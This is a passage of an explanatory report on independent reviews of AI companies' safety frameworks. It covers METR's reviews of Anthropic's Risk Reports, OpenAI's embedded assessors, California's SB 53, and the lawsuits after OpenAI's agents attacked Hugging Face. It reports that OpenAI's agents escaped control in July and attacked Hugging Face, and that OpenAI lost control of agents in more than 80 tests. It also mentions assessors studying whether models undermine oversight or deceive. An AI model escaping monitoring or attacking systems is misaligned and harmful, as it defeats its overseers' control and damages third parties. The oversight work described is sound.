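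Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields has found that people do better work when they expect an audit. Staff also sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Reviews could reassure competitors too, which matters because some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when its rivals are careless.

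Outside reviews require fees and staff time, and they create a risk of leaks. During a security review, an employee of Amazon's cloud business found a weakness in a system and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging the files they open, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. A review that finds no problems could also create false confidence if staff were guarded in what they told the reviewers.

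The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from auditing in other industries. One of the paper's contributors worked at METR, which the paper lists as a possible reviewer. A company could also easily keep the minimalist version separate from its actual practice, because it could pick the reviewer, show it some organisation charts, and announce only that a review had taken place.

### The reviews Anthropic has had

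By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised compliance reviews. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public log of the policy described four shortfalls from the company's own 2024 review, but no findings from an outside reviewer. An outside reviewer may have reported privately, so the log doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its promise.

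Most of the reviews that outsiders have published are about whether Anthropic's Risk Reports are adequate. A common weakness of auditing is that the company under review usually chooses the auditor and can replace it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust addresses this weakness through its power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report shows what an outside reviewer can find. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests could not show whether this was true because the model did too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

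METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose for the model replacing a junior researcher within three months was "<50%", which covers everything from no chance to nearly even odds. The survey also opened by stating that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out. Anthropic asked only the five employees who had not at first chosen the lowest answer to clarify their responses. It then reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't.

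METR also objected that the Risk Report did not address the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up research before automating all of it. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

Outsiders could not have found most of these flaws without access to the survey's questions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the 16 employees and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. But METR began its formal review in March, after Opus 4.6 was in public use, so the criticism came too late to affect the release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not, and it redacted nothing.

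Anthropic had the same veto over a short METR review of its August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they used only the internal version of the report. Their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks before publication, and Anthropic again redacted nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It said evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate.

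METR saw far more evidence under its newer arrangements, but readers did not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions, describe the important ones and publish its main conclusions. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's judgement of it.

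METR published its finding about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, five days before the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. In between, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR's review may have contributed to the announcement, since Anthropic saw the text before publication. But the company had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so the order of events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

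### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI then published principles for assessors that give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named the first four groups.

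| Assessor | What it will study | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no fee |
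| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also refers to "scoped rules of access". Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI approved that employee in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat.

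OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised more than this kind of pilot, so OpenAI has so far kept the promise in part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment.

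The rules on publication may limit the public's knowledge more than the missing chat messages do. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, so public reports would omit a dangerous category of model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still get Transluce's full findings. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

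Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms let readers see where a report is incomplete, but not what the missing evidence would have shown.

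OpenAI has not assigned any of the four to check whether it followed its Preparedness Framework. An assessor might discover a breach while studying something else, but someone would still have to compare the company's conduct with the framework's text.

### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before because he considered it too burdensome for developers. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 focuses on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a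 report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as a way to gather evidence while AI is still changing quickly.

The strictest duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it carried out under the framework.

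The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether the company is complying with its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

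SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break a commitment in its framework, but the company can delete the commitment before it falls due if it publishes its reasons. An openly explained retreat like Anthropic's in February would probably be lawful even if the document it changed had been its framework under SB 53.

The first prominent test of SB 53's reporting duty came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No rule required disclosure of the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. KQED also reported this gap. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

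New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also cover frameworks, transparency and incidents, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, the EU maximum could be hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

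### Two complaints from The Midas Project

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex and the Preparedness Framework's disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". If OpenAI's reading of the requirement's ambiguous wording was reasonable, a court might not find a violation, so vague wording can protect a company legally as well as make its conduct harder to check.

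The September complaint was about a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May and uses to comply with SB 53. It covers four categories of risk, with three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and none for harmful manipulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies may choose their own rules but have to follow them once they are set.

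OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It pointed to its system cards and said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach, while the newer document showed how its practices fitted the law.

The text supports part of the complaint. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the tiers for loss of control were still exploratory. It did not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model, but it said that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also said that it records its risk assessment results in what California law calls transparency reports, and the law requires companies to publish summaries of those assessments.

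The missing label matters less for cybersecurity, because readers could work out the tier. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, which is defined almost the same way as the top cyber tier in the legal document. Readers could not work out the loss-of-control tier, because the Preparedness Framework has no general rating for that risk. Astra's published tests of cheating and monitoring were relevant to the risk but did not assess it overall. On this evidence, OpenAI seems to have kept its commitment only in part. A court would have to decide whether that violated SB 53, and The Midas Project can't bring the case itself.

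Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million in fines, which is less than experts estimated it spent on computing power to investigate the July incident. A fine of this size is unlikely to change a decision about a major product, but a public finding that the company had broken a safety law might.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page, unfair competition and public nuisance. A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether OpenAI followed its framework.

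Bonta alleges early in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also makes the broader claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

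According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap shows how incomplete a public count of incidents can be, but it alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, because SB 53 covers only certain serious incidents. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation.

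OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. A problem shared by other companies could be a reason for a law that covers all of them, but it does not settle whether OpenAI's public statements were true.

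OpenAI has acknowledged that its models escaped and that it was not monitoring the one mainly responsible. It is much less clear that this violated its Preparedness Framework, because the framework's requirements for research models are vague. California may therefore find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public than that it violated the framework.

Four nonprofits filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also begins with the July attack and cites other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Like California's suit, it relies on a general business law that predates safety frameworks.

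### Do companies promise less when a promise has legal force?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the rules it wrote, but sets few requirements for how strict those rules must be. A company that promises to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous therefore takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. Companies' emissions targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, which suggests that AI companies might also drop their commitments under SB 53.

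Anthropic and OpenAI have each dealt with this risk by writing two documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law.

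| Subject | OpenAI's voluntary framework | OpenAI's legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the most dangerous level | Halt development until safeguards for that level are specified | No explicit duty to halt; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Loss of control | No general category, but AI self-improvement is covered | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Included, but with no tiers defined |
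| Competitor clause | Yes | No |

The legal document is stronger in some ways. It covers more kinds of danger and has no competitor clause, and in it OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. But it omits the promise to halt development, the most demanding one OpenAI has made. OpenAI states that the legal document is its framework for the purposes of SB 53, so the duty to follow a published framework may not cover that promise.

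In court, a separate compliance document may protect OpenAI less than it seems to. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and the legal one refers readers to the voluntary one for details of how the company governs releases. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if OpenAI misrepresented, in either document, how it manages catastrophic risks. And California's lawsuit relies on OpenAI's more general public statements.

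It is hard to show that the law made OpenAI or Anthropic promise less. OpenAI published its legal framework three months after The Midas Project first accused it of breaking SB 53, but it left the promise to halt in the Preparedness Framework, and that promise influenced how it handled Astra. Anthropic deleted its pause commitment two months after publishing its compliance document. By then the commitment was in a voluntary policy, so Anthropic probably didn't delete it for fear of a $1 million fine. xAI, which says its single framework complies with California's law, has not promised more than the companies with two frameworks.

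Having two documents may even protect ambitious promises, because lawyers have less reason to object to a promise that carries little risk of a fine. But the law then gives the least support to the promises that are hardest to keep. Lawmakers could address this by specifying more of what a framework must contain. *Trust but Verify* notes that California still has to decide how detailed it wants frameworks to be, and it would have to avoid writing today's mistakes into law. A stricter minimum would at least stop a company from reducing its legal risk simply by promising less.

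### The deadline for hiring auditors

The federal government has used a voluntary agreement instead of a law. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

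Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of carrying out the accord, according to Mowshowitz. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company names an auditor by the deadline, but that will not tell them whether the auditor may examine compliance with the company's safety framework or publish what it finds. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.
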